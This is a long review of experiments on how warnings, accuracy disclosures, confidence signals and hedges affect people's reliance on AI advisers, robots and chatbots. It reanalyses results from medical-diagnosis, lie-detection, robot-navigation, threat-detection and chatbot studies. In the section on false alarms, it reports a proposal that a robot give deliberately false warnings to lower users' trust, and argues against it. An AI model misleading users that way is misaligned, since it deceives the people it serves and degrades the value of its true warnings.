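Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested general warnings about AI error in three experiments with a simulated medical AI. In the first, 175 university students played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. Each image of tissue contained dark and light cells, and the students had learned that a majority of one colour meant disease. The AI labelled 60 images positive or negative. It was right on 50 and wrong on the 10 in which 40% of the cells were dark. The students then classified another 25 images without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its error.

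Before starting, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The first two messages contain the same information, so any difference between those groups would come from the framing. The AI's true error rate was 16.7%, so both figures were rounded.

On the first five images with wrong advice, the groups did not differ significantly. On the next five, the uninformed students made more errors than before, while the other two groups made roughly as many. The students who had read the 20% message made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed ones on these later images. The message may therefore have worked by keeping students from following the AI's advice more and more often. Students had some reason to become less careful, because Vicente and Matute had arranged the images so that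 the AI made no errors in the first ten.

The effect was fragile. The differences between the three groups were not significant (p = .068) in a separate analysis that averaged each student's errors over all ten images with wrong advice and accounted for which colour stood for disease. The choice of colour, which should not matter, had a larger effect than the message.

Vicente and Matute's data do not establish their conclusion that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The 20% group differed significantly from the uninformed group and the 80% group did not, but when Vicente and Matute compared the two informed groups directly, on the same five images, they found no significant difference (p = .997). Earlier results on framing, which they review, are mixed. Lacson and colleagues found that framing changed how people used an automated aid for spotting a letter among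 other letters. Kim and Song found that people trusted an AI less and accepted less of its advice after reading either its error rate or its accuracy, with no difference between the two.

The first experiment also provides only weak evidence that a message prevents people from taking on an AI's bias. When the students worked alone afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly on the kind of image the AI had misjudged. Vicente and Matute also included images split evenly between dark and light cells, which have no right answer. The uninformed students classified these in line with the AI's bias 54% of the time, compared with 45% and 46% in the informed groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

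The second experiment used a message with no percentage, closer to the ones in chatbots. 100 participants read a warning about possible errors and biases in AI, and 98 others received no warning. This general message did reduce how much participants acquired the AI's bias. Whether the AI missed the disease or reported it where it was absent made no significant difference.

In their third experiment, with 243 participants, Vicente and Matute added a group that read the warning but then worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection against the bias, but participants with AI support still made more errors than those who worked alone, so removing the AI would have reduced errors on this task more than the warning did.

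### Why fewer errors on wrong advice can mislead

The first experiment used a simple task, which affects how to interpret its results. In earlier work with the same kind of task, people performed well without help because the rule was clear and they could see the cells. Someone who can do a task well alone loses little by ignoring an AI's advice, even when the advice is right. Vicente and Matute's main measure excludes that loss because it counts only errors on images where the AI was wrong.

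In a hypothetical example with the same 60 images, a user accepts the AI's label for 40% of the images without looking at them and judges the rest by eye. A warning reduces the share accepted without looking to 20%, but doesn't help the user choose which labels to check.

| User's own accuracy | Images accepted blindly | Errors on the 10 with wrong advice | Errors on the 50 with right advice | Total errors |
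|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 20% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| 60% | 20% | 5.2 | 16.0 | 21.2 |

Both users make fewer errors where the AI is wrong and more where it is right. The skilled user, who is more accurate than the AI, makes fewer errors overall, but the less skilled user makes almost three more. Counting only errors on wrong advice would make the warning look successful in both cases.

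Many people consult an AI because they are not good at the task themselves. A warning that reduces errors among students counting coloured cells may therefore harm patients reading about their symptoms, even if it changes both groups' behaviour in the same way. A warning that improved people's own accuracy by prompting them to look harder at every image could help either group.

The students' beliefs about the AI only loosely matched their behaviour. At the end, Vicente and Matute asked them to estimate how often it had been wrong. The uninformed group gave the most accurate average estimate, 22.3%, but made the most errors by following its wrong advice. Evidently, users can know an AI's approximate error rate without knowing which answers to reject. Students who trusted AI in healthcare more made more of these errors, but the correlation was .37, so trust accounted for only about 14% of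 the variation.

The group that had read the 20% message estimated an error rate of 27.3%. The group that had read that 80% of the advice was correct estimated a much higher rate, 35%, and its answers varied much more. A few of these students may have entered the AI's accuracy by mistake instead of its error rate. If eight of the 52 had answered 80% and the rest had answered like the 20% group, the average and spread would be close to those reported. If they didn't make this mistake, the message meant to reassure people left them with a poorer opinion of the AI than the warning did.

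### Disclosing the quality of an AI lie detector

The same accuracy statement can help with one AI and have no effect with another. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants earned money for picking the truthful contestant, and random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

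Each participant judged five transcripts alone, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The guesses came from the language model GPT-4, but Bhattacharya and colleagues selected them to create advisors that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Only some participants learned their advisor's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| Advisor's accuracy | Final result when accuracy was hidden | Final result when accuracy was disclosed |
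|---|---|---|
| 20% | Significantly worse than people's own guesses | No such drop |
| 40% | Slightly worse, but not significantly | No improvement on people's own guesses |
| 60% | Significantly better | Significantly better |

Disclosing the advisors' accuracy made participants rely less on the two weaker advisors but had little effect on their reliance on the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to what people expected of the AI. Participants who did not know an advisor's accuracy tended to assume that it was better than 20% or 40%, so those figures were lower than expected, while 60% was in line with their expectations. In Kim and Song's study, however, any information about performance lowered people's acceptance of advice. Expectations could explain both results if Kim and Song's participants had expected an AI to be right more than 80% of the time.

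If people who have since become used to more capable AI expect a lie detector to be more than 60% accurate, the same disclosure might now discourage them from using an advisor that would improve their results.

Participants' choices were broadly sensible. An advisor that is right 20% of the time is worse than a random guess, so nobody should adopt its choice. Its choice is still informative, because the contestant it picks has a 20% chance of being the honest one and each of the other two has a 40% chance. A participant with no other clues should therefore rule out that contestant, but the experiment only let participants keep their first guess or adopt the AI's. The advisor that was right 40% of the time may have been little better than the participants, who beat chance on the transcripts that came with it, so they may have had little to gain from its guesses.

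Disclosure therefore helped people calibrate their overall reliance on an advisor. This is much weaker evidence that they learned to tell the advisor's right guesses from its wrong ones. Four of the 20% advisor's five guesses were wrong, so a participant who adopted fewer of them at random would mostly have avoided wrong advice. Because only one of its guesses was right, there is very little evidence on whether disclosure also made people reject good advice.

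The advisors were also paired with different transcripts. Participants working alone did worse than chance on the 20% advisor's transcripts, so the cases that misled the AI seem to have misled people as well. Comparisons between advisors therefore mix the advisor's quality with the difficulty of the transcripts. Comparing disclosure with no disclosure for the same advisor avoids this problem.

### Standing notices in products

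A line under the text box saying that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles the general message in Vicente and Matute's second experiment. But participants read that message and then classified 60 images with the AI's help in one sitting, whereas a regular chatbot user sees the line every day and may stop noticing it.

The line also reaches only people who have already decided to use the product, and they may be especially inclined to accept its answers. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which only a minority of participants chose to consult an AI, but those who did almost always accepted its verdict. A warning before that choice might have kept some people from consulting the AI, while a later one would have had to change the minds of people already disposed to believe it.

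The effect of a general warning is hard to measure by observing a product in use. If every user sees the warning, there is no unwarned group for comparison. If users follow more advice after a company rewords or removes it, the cause may be an improvement to the model in the same month. A proper test would hide the warning from randomly chosen users and then check which of the answers they accepted were right. A company can easily hide the warning, but checking the answers is much harder because nobody has graded the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot.

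Disclaimers inside the replies, such as a sentence advising the reader to see a doctor, vary more, so researchers can count how often a model includes one. But this count doesn't measure what readers do with the replies. Fewer disclaimers could mean that the model omits needed warnings more often, that its medical answers have become more accurate, or that people are asking it different questions.

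A more useful record would compare how often disclaimers appear on right and wrong answers. If a model attaches one to 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, seeing a disclaimer doubles the odds that the answer is wrong. If 10% of all its answers are wrong, about 18% of those with a disclaimer would be wrong. Researchers would still have to observe readers to find out whether they checked those answers more often than the rest.

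These limits matter for regulation because lawmakers rely on people to catch an AI's errors. According to Vicente and Matute, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-impact areas, where users need to understand how reliable a tool is and how it may be biased. They add that current laws do not define adequate oversight. In their first experiment, neither message included the fact that would have helped an overseer, which was that the AI misjudged images with 40% dark cells.

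## Experiments on forecasts tied to a particular task or moment

A specific warning gives users a reason to treat one task differently from another. Researchers have tested whether users act on such warnings by comparing signals that come before an agent's mistakes with similar signals given at random, or with no signal.

### Tones of voice

An informative signal comes more often before a mistake than before a success, and early enough for someone to act on it. Suppose a robot scratches its head before 80% of its mistakes and 10% of its successes. A head-scratch then multiplies the odds of a mistake by eight. If the robot scratches its head before 30% of both, the gesture doesn't change the odds, and stepping in after it is no better than stepping in at random.

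In the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, trust depends on information about how automation will perform in a particular situation. The model defines trust as people's confidence in their ability to predict the automation's errors. People predict how it will perform under the conditions they see, then compare the prediction with the result. Their confidence in their next prediction rises if the two match and falls if they don't. In the model, other factors, such as a good overall record or a humanlike face, affect trust only by helping people predict errors. People who know only that a system is highly reliable should therefore have brittle trust, because they can't tell which conditions will make it fail.

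Being able to predict an agent's errors is a narrower idea than the attitude that Lee and See call trust. A user could predict every error of an agent that is always wrong and still have no reason to give it work.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested the model with a simulated submarine periscope. Students identified the type and heading of 96 ships with advice from an automated system that was right on only half of them. They could accept the advice or enter their own answer, and they learned straight away whether they were right. The analysis covered 93 students, each of whom heard one of three voices:

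- a monotone;
- a voice that rose or fell at random;
- a voice that fell when the system was right and rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of its answer was wrong.

Students with the third voice learned what the tones meant and practised telling them apart. Their average d′, which measures how well people separate right advice from wrong, was 4.54, compared with 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random tones. A user with no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones at a d′ of 4.54, and about 85% and 15% at 2.06.

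Carter and colleagues had told every student, including those who heard the other two voices, that the system worked well in clear conditions, struggled in haze and did worse still in fog, especially with distant ships. The system was right on every ship in clear weather and wrong on every ship in fog. It was right on 67% of near ships and 33% of far ones overall, which implies that in haze it was right on all the near ships and wrong on all the far ones. An attentive student could therefore have predicted every error from the weather and distance, without the tone. Discrimination was still far better with the tone, presumably because students who heard it didn't have to work out the rule and apply it 96 times.

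Trust ratings followed these differences only loosely. Students gave the informative voice an average rating of 5.39, the random tones 4.90 and the monotone 4.55. There was very strong evidence that students trusted the informative voice more than the monotone, but almost none that they trusted it more than the random tones, even though d′ was more than twice as high with the informative voice. Whether the system appeared as a humanoid robot or a camera lens made no difference to trust ratings or discrimination.

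The informative tone was never wrong, and no real agent's forecasts are that accurate. The experiment therefore suggests how much effect a perfect signal can have, but it did not test how users would respond to a voice that sometimes sounded certain about a wrong answer.

### Confidence stated before a task

An agent can forecast its own errors by rehearsing the task. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used a simulated robot that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Solid obstacles blocked its way, patches of debris could knock it onto a neighbouring square, and a crater ended the task. A planning program worked out the best move from each square, and the robot then rehearsed the task 100 times in simulation.

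Each simulated run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater, and lost one for every move. Conlon and colleagues counted a run as good if its total was zero or more. The program then compared the good runs with the bad ones, based on both their number and how good or bad they were, and converted the ratio into a confidence score. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, uses a scale from −1 (complete lack of confidence) to +1 (complete confidence).

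Suppose that 80 runs reach the goal in 30 moves, earning 70 points each, and that 20 end in a crater after 15 moves, at −115 points each. The good runs total 5,600 points and the bad ones −2,300, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. On the scale that Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe, certain success scores +1, a ratio of 5 to 1 scores about two-thirds, and even odds score 0. Dividing the difference between the two totals by their sum gives all of these values. Here it gives 3,300 / 7,900, or about 0.42. (The formula printed in Conlon and colleagues' paper never gives a score below zero, so it cannot have produced the negative scores in their own table.)

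The robot translated the score into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". A score of 0.42 counted as "good", so the participant would read before the task that the robot "has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

The 155 participants, recruited online, could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the mission. For some, the robot's reports came from the simulations, while for others they were picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without any report. The robot followed its plan for some participants and made a random move about half of the time for others.

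Missions failed less often with informed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22 for this association, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), but their test statistic and total of 904 missions give a value closer to 0.15. Their test also treats the missions as independent, although each participant carried out several, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

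It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reports' accuracy. The comparison left out missions with random reports. Participants also aborted more missions when the robot gave a report, so some of the reduction in failures may have come from missions they aborted.

Aborting was sometimes the right choice. Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they steered. Letting the robot drive all the way earned more points on average than aborting only if its chance of success was above 40%. A participant who aborted after a "very bad" report might have been using the forecast well or being needlessly cautious, and the number of aborted missions doesn't show which.

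To see how people divided the work, Conlon and colleagues calculated a control proportion:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The measure runs from −1, when the participant makes every move, to +1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 8, it is (24 − 8) / 32 = 0.5. Participants left more of the driving to the robot after a "good" or "very good" report than after a "bad" or "very bad" one. They did this when the reports were informed, but they also tended to follow reports regardless of accuracy. An uninformative forecast can therefore lead people to take over from a robot that would have succeeded or to leave a struggling one alone.

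Informed reports did not significantly raise participants' ratings of the robot's capability (p = .06) or reliability (p = .25). Better driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect the questionnaire was at fault, because participants may have rated how well the robot drove rather than how well it judged its own chances. Here too, a forecast changed what people did but had little effect on the trust they reported.

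An agent that relies only on rehearsal to judge itself can miss any failure that its simulation leaves out, and other kinds of self-forecast share this weakness. The simulations, as the paper describes them, assumed that the robot would follow its plan, so the robot that made random moves half of the time would have been too confident, even when its reports counted as informed. Israelsen and colleagues list the expected outcome as only one of five things that an agent should assess about itself. The others are whether it has understood what the user wants, whether its model of the world is accurate, whether its planning method is good enough for the task, and how it has done on similar tasks before.

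### Success rates and likely failures

People don't always learn much from a numerical forecast, even though a number should be more precise than a label like "good". In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts for household robots that run on foundation models, general-purpose models that can attempt many different tasks. Such a robot will often face requests that nobody has tested it on.

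The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 requests to a robot, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. Depending on the request, they saw the robot's estimated chance of success, its most likely way of failing, its success rate on a similar task, a failure on a similar task, some combination of these, or nothing. They rated their confidence in the robot and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The "estimates" were real test results, so they were better than the forecasts a robot could normally give.

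Only the estimated chance of success significantly improved participants' predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded on about 66% of attempts on average, so participants would have done better by predicting success every time. The scoring may partly explain this. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task", counting agreement as predicting success and any other answer, including a neutral one, as predicting failure. A participant who thought success slightly more likely than not could reasonably have chosen the neutral answer.

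High success rates made participants more comfortable with having the robot do the task in their home. Descriptions of failures did not, although 63% of participants found the descriptions of estimated failures useful and 71% found those of past failures useful. Comfort and predictions of success or failure are poor tests of how useful such descriptions are. Knowing that a robot would most likely fail by dropping a vase does little to help its owner predict whether it will succeed, but the owner can stand close enough to catch the vase. Participants watching videos could not do that. In a small follow-up, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby, and one of them worried about what a dropped can would do to a tile floor.

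### Confidence that changes during the work

A forecast made before a task can go out of date during it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a system that helped pilots detect and respond to ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other half also saw the system's continually updated confidence in its current performance.

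The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. The extra reversals are a good sign, since a pilot who has heard only that a system is usually right has less reason to abandon its advice halfway through. But the lower number of stalls doesn't show whether the pilots became better at rejecting wrong advice, quicker to accept right advice, or both.

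Other experiments have found no such benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Information about the adviser's confidence did not help them use its advice more accurately, and it did not change their decision time, workload or trust. The paper notes that several studies with better results gave people a second task to do at the same time. People may depend more on a confidence display when they have little time to inspect the problem themselves.

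McGuirl and Sarter's result fits this explanation, since a pilot on approach has many other tasks. Carter and colleagues' result fits it less well, because their students had only one task and still benefited greatly from the tone of voice. The quality of the signal may explain the difference, since a rising tone meant that the answer was certainly wrong, while a moderate confidence level leaves the user to decide what to do.

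People can also overlook an accurate display. Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) had participants look for potholes with a drone. In bad weather, a reliability indicator showed that the drone's automatic inspection had become much less accurate. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the automatic inspection, even though they would have done better by eye. Those who also received a cue to reconsider their trust distinguished potholes more accurately in bad weather. The cue added little information to the indicator, but it was harder to ignore.

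### Which probability to give

"Ninety-five per cent accurate" can describe several properties of a system, and some of them are of little help in deciding what to do next. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three kinds of figure in an experiment with 60 participants. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector searched drone photographs for a person, who counted as a threat, and sounded an alarm when it found one. They could check the photographs themselves, but only by leaving the joystick task.

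Each participant received one kind of figure and used two detectors, one more reliable than the other. The table gives the figures for the less reliable detector. The table's last two columns show how often participants accepted the lack of an alert without checking the photographs.

| Figure given | What it measures | Value for the weaker detector | Silence accepted, weaker detector | Silence accepted, better detector |
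|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | How often the detector is right | 74% | 47% | 80% |
| Predictive values | How often an alarm means a threat; how often silence means none | 54%; 92% | 84% | 91% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | How often a threat sets off the alarm; how often the absence of one leaves it silent | 87%; 69% | 38% | 60% |

Of the three, the predictive values are the most specific to the user's purpose because they give separate forecasts for alarms and for silence. A participant who hears no alarm can see the chance that there is no threat. A hit rate gives the chance of an alarm when a threat is present, but the user is trying to find out whether there is a threat. Converting hit rates into predictive values requires Bayes' rule and an estimate of how common threats are.

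Du and colleagues illustrate the conversion with an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. One bag in a hundred contains a threat, so among 10,000 bags, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 bags with threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. A security officer who took the scanner's 95% hit rate to be the chance that an alarm is real would overestimate that chance about sixfold.

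Participants who knew the predictive values or the overall success rate earned more points in total than those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. They gained these points on the joystick task, because they spent less time on checks that rarely found anything. They did not find threats more accurately. The kind of figure had no significant effect on trust. Since every group had figures, the experiment can't show whether giving hit rates is better or worse than giving no figures.

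The kind of figure also did not significantly affect how often people acted on an alarm without checking it. With the weaker detector, they did so 18% to 33% of the time. Du and colleagues conclude that participants checked too often, because they take the ideal rate of acting without checking to be 54%, the share of alarms that were real. But someone who accepts 54% of alarms at random will accept many of the false ones and check many of the real ones. It makes more sense to base the ideal rate on the value of checking an alarm.

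A correct decision about a threat earned up to five points. An alarm from the weaker detector had a 46% chance of being false, so checking it could gain up to 0.46 × 5 = 2.3 points, before subtracting points lost through a slower response and time away from the joystick. When the detector was silent, the chance of a threat was 8%, so a check could gain at most 0.4 points. Checking most alarms and few silences was therefore a reasonable policy, and the participants who knew the predictive values came closest to it.

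The same choice arises when an AI agent flags its own doubtful answers. A developer may advertise the hit rate, such as that the agent flags 90% of its errors, but the user needs to know how often a flagged answer is wrong and how often an unflagged one is.

### False alarms and misses

De Visser and colleagues predicted that users would lose trust in an agent that repeatedly warned of failures that did not happen. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, tested false alarms and false assurances. Their 32 participants wore headsets that showed a virtual robot arm in a real room and worked with the arm to remove screws from electric-car batteries. The first battery had no rusty screws, and the last had only rusty ones. The researchers warned participants that the robot's behaviour with rusty screws was uncertain and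 that hitting the battery could cause an explosion.

All participants first did two runs with the robot silent. It removed every screw in one run and failed on the rusty ones in the other. Half then did two more runs with the successful robot, and the other half did two more with the failing one. In these runs the robot announced "I can" or "I cannot" before each rusty screw, correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

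| What the robot did with rusty screws | Silent | Correct announcements | Incorrect announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed them | 5.81 | 5.62 ("I can") | 4.50 ("I cannot") |
| Failed | 3.25 | 4.88 ("I cannot") | 4.19 ("I can") |

Compared with runs in which the robot stayed silent, false alarms lowered trust by 1.3 points when the robot never failed, and correct warnings raised it by 1.6 points when the robot was failing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the other two comparisons with silent runs were not. Correct assurances had no measurable effect on trust in a robot that was already succeeding, so Alhaji and colleagues suggest that a robot need only comment when it expects to fail.

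The benefit of correct warnings is probably smaller than 1.6 points, because the silent runs always came first and participants had already seen the robot fail and cause an explosion by the later runs. When the robot gave false assurances and then failed, trust was still 0.9 points higher than in the silent run, though this difference could be due to chance. If familiarity accounts for that rise, correct warnings added about 0.7 points. The comparison between the correct and incorrect runs is fairer because their order varied between participants.

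The study did not measure reliance. After the robot announced "I cannot", some participants hesitated, but the only way to continue was to tell it to go ahead. If participants could have removed the screw themselves, they might have valued a correct warning more, and they would have done unnecessary work after each false alarm.

Alhaji and colleagues also propose that a robot could give deliberately false warnings to reduce trust that has become too high. Their results suggest that this would lower the trust rating. But users would also learn that the robot can often do what it says it cannot, which would make its next true warning less useful. A false warning also makes users rely less on the robot for work it would have done well.

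Every warning the robot gave in the false-alarm runs was wrong, which is true of few real agents. Most of an accurate agent's warnings may still be false alarms, for the same reason that most of the airport scanner's alarms are. In the 100-task example at the start, one task in five was hard, but errors can be much rarer than that. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. It could warn freely, flagging 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, or sparingly, flagging 50% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones.

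| | Warns freely | Warns sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Right answers flagged (false alarms) | 95 | 19 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 30% | 57% |
| Wrong answers not flagged (misses) | 10 | 25 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The sparing agent's warnings are more likely to be right, but the answers it doesn't flag are more likely to be wrong. Which agent is better depends on how many checks it is worth making to catch one error. Assume that a check always finds an error if there is one. With the agent that warns freely, a user who checks the 135 flagged answers finds 40 errors, or one for every 3.4 checks. Checking the other 865 answers would find ten more, or one for every 86.5 checks. If catching an error is worth 30 checks, the user should check only the flagged answers. If it is worth 200, as it might be in a hospital,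 the user should check every answer. The warnings then save no work, and a user who skips the unflagged answers will miss ten errors.

A user who checks the sparing agent's unflagged answers finds one error per 38 checks. If missing an error is as bad as doing 50 checks, the user should check all of the sparing agent's answers, but only the flagged ones from the agent that warns freely. The agent with more false alarms then saves the user far more work, as long as the user keeps checking flagged answers even though seven in ten warnings are false.

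## Experiments on chatbots that say they are unsure of an answer

A chatbot can also forecast the accuracy of an answer it has already written. Suppose the lawyer's agent reports, "I'm not sure, but the lease seems to end on 31 March." This hedge is an accuracy forecast because nobody has checked the date yet. The agent is predicting that the lawyer may well find a different date in the scan.

A warning about later tasks lets the lawyer reassign the work before the agent starts. A hedge comes with the answer, which is too late for that, but the lawyer can check the answer immediately, using any reasons and sources the agent gave.

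### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Few laypeople would know the answers, and a quick web search would not reveal them. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. One saw no hedges. The second saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without AI. Everyone could consult other sources.

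The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. The group without AI never saw the AI's answers, so their matches show how often people reach the same answer on their own. The d′ values, which measure how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, are rough because they come from group averages.

| Group | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | d′ |
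|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |

Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong, but no less often when it was right. They answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, significantly more than the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Participants who saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly better than the group that saw none.

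The group without AI did best, at 74.2%, but the AI that the other groups used was wrong half of the time. If people treated a better AI's answers in the same way, it would have to be right on about 75% of questions for those who saw no hedges to do as well as people working alone, and on about 58% for those who saw first-person hedges.

The evidence is mixed on Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Participants were significantly less willing to use the AI after first-person hedges (2.91 out of 5) than after impersonal ones (3.36) or none (3.25). Their beliefs about its trustworthiness did not differ measurably, but that score averaged ability, benevolence and integrity, so opposite changes in these could have offset each other.

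Impersonal hedges reduced agreement with individual answers more than first-person hedges did. Participants in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the AI's unhedged answers and 70.9% of its hedged ones. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, but the difference was not significant. This may be because the two groups explained the uncertainty differently. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed it to the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. Users may therefore take a first-person hedge partly as a general warning about the chatbot, and an impersonal one more as a specific warning about the question.

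A few participants explained the AI's hedging less favorably, for example as a way "to absolve it of responsibility". According to the theory that warnings are evidence of honesty, this suspicion weakens that evidence.

### Whether hedges only lower agreement

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, and participants could not have used the hedges to tell which answers to reject. The comparison between groups therefore does not rule out that hedges merely discourage people from accepting a chatbot's answers.

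Hedges look less useful when hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones. A first-person hedge lowered agreement from 92.9% to 89.2% when the AI was right and from 56.4% to 48.0% when it was wrong. The second fall looks larger, but rates near 100% have less room to move. The discrimination measure d′, which allows for this, was 1.3 with and without the hedge. With impersonal hedges, d′ fell from about 1.2 on unhedged answers to 0.9 on hedged ones. On any particular answer, the hedge therefore seems to have lowered agreement without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

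Unless the improvement between groups is partly chance, it must have another source. Seeing hedges on some answers may have led people to think harder about all of them. This explanation fits the first-person group's d′, which was close to that of people who worked without AI. People who research a question themselves tend to agree with right answers and disagree with wrong ones, even without having seen them. But these comparisons were exploratory and based on eight questions, so small differences in d′ mean little.

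The honesty account also predicts that hedges could make people too ready to accept unhedged answers. There was no sign of this. Participants in the first-person group agreed with 56.4% of the unhedged wrong answers and those in the impersonal group with 67.2%, compared with 67.0% among people who never saw a hedge.

Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what informative hedges could do. Suppose a chatbot hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and people respond to each hedge as they did in the experiment. With impersonal hedges, agreement would be:

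- when the AI is right: 0.8 × 94.8% + 0.2 × 83.1% ≈ 92%;
- when the AI is wrong: 0.2 × 67.2% + 0.8 × 52.0% ≈ 55%.

The d′ would be about 1.3, compared with 0.96 for random hedges. People would still agree with more than half of the wrong answers, because a hedge only sometimes changes their decision. They might respond more strongly after learning that the hedges were informative, as the students did with the tones of voice in Carter and colleagues' study.

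Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing users a language model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. A third saw a score for each step in a diagram of the argument, and a fourth saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

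| Uncertainty shown | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Shading for each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

None of the displays measurably changed how well participants separated right answers from wrong ones, and none improved their accuracy. Word shading significantly increased agreement overall, though a warning would be expected to reduce it. The shading shows how probable each word was according to the model, not whether the claim is true. A model may give a word in a correct sentence a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, and it may give a false date a high one.

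Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays failed to help partly because models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. They deliberately did not restrict the study to answers with good estimates. The results therefore reflect how typical estimates at the time affected users, and better estimates might have helped.

In other experiments, hedges led people to accept fewer answers, but the results don't show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave 68 people a chatbot's answers to factual questions, along with its reasoning. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, 91% when it ended with no such statement, and 84% when it ended with a hedge. The "incorrect" cases had faulty reasoning but not necessarily a wrong answer. In the paper's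 printed example, the chatbot correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast, even in the version whose reasoning places the city in California. Anyone who rejected that answer because of a hedge would have relied too little on the chatbot.

When a chatbot hedges every answer, its hedges act as a general warning. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a science tutor that always expressed uncertainty. The effects on learning were mixed, and Li and colleagues recommend making the uncertainty signal more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Learners who stop using the tutor avoid its wrong answers but also miss its correct explanations.

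### Whether people check the answer

A hedge might also prompt people to check an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that give people false information, distinguishes reliance from two steps that can come before it. These are scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and verification, which is comparing the answer with another source. People can try to verify an answer and still miss the error.

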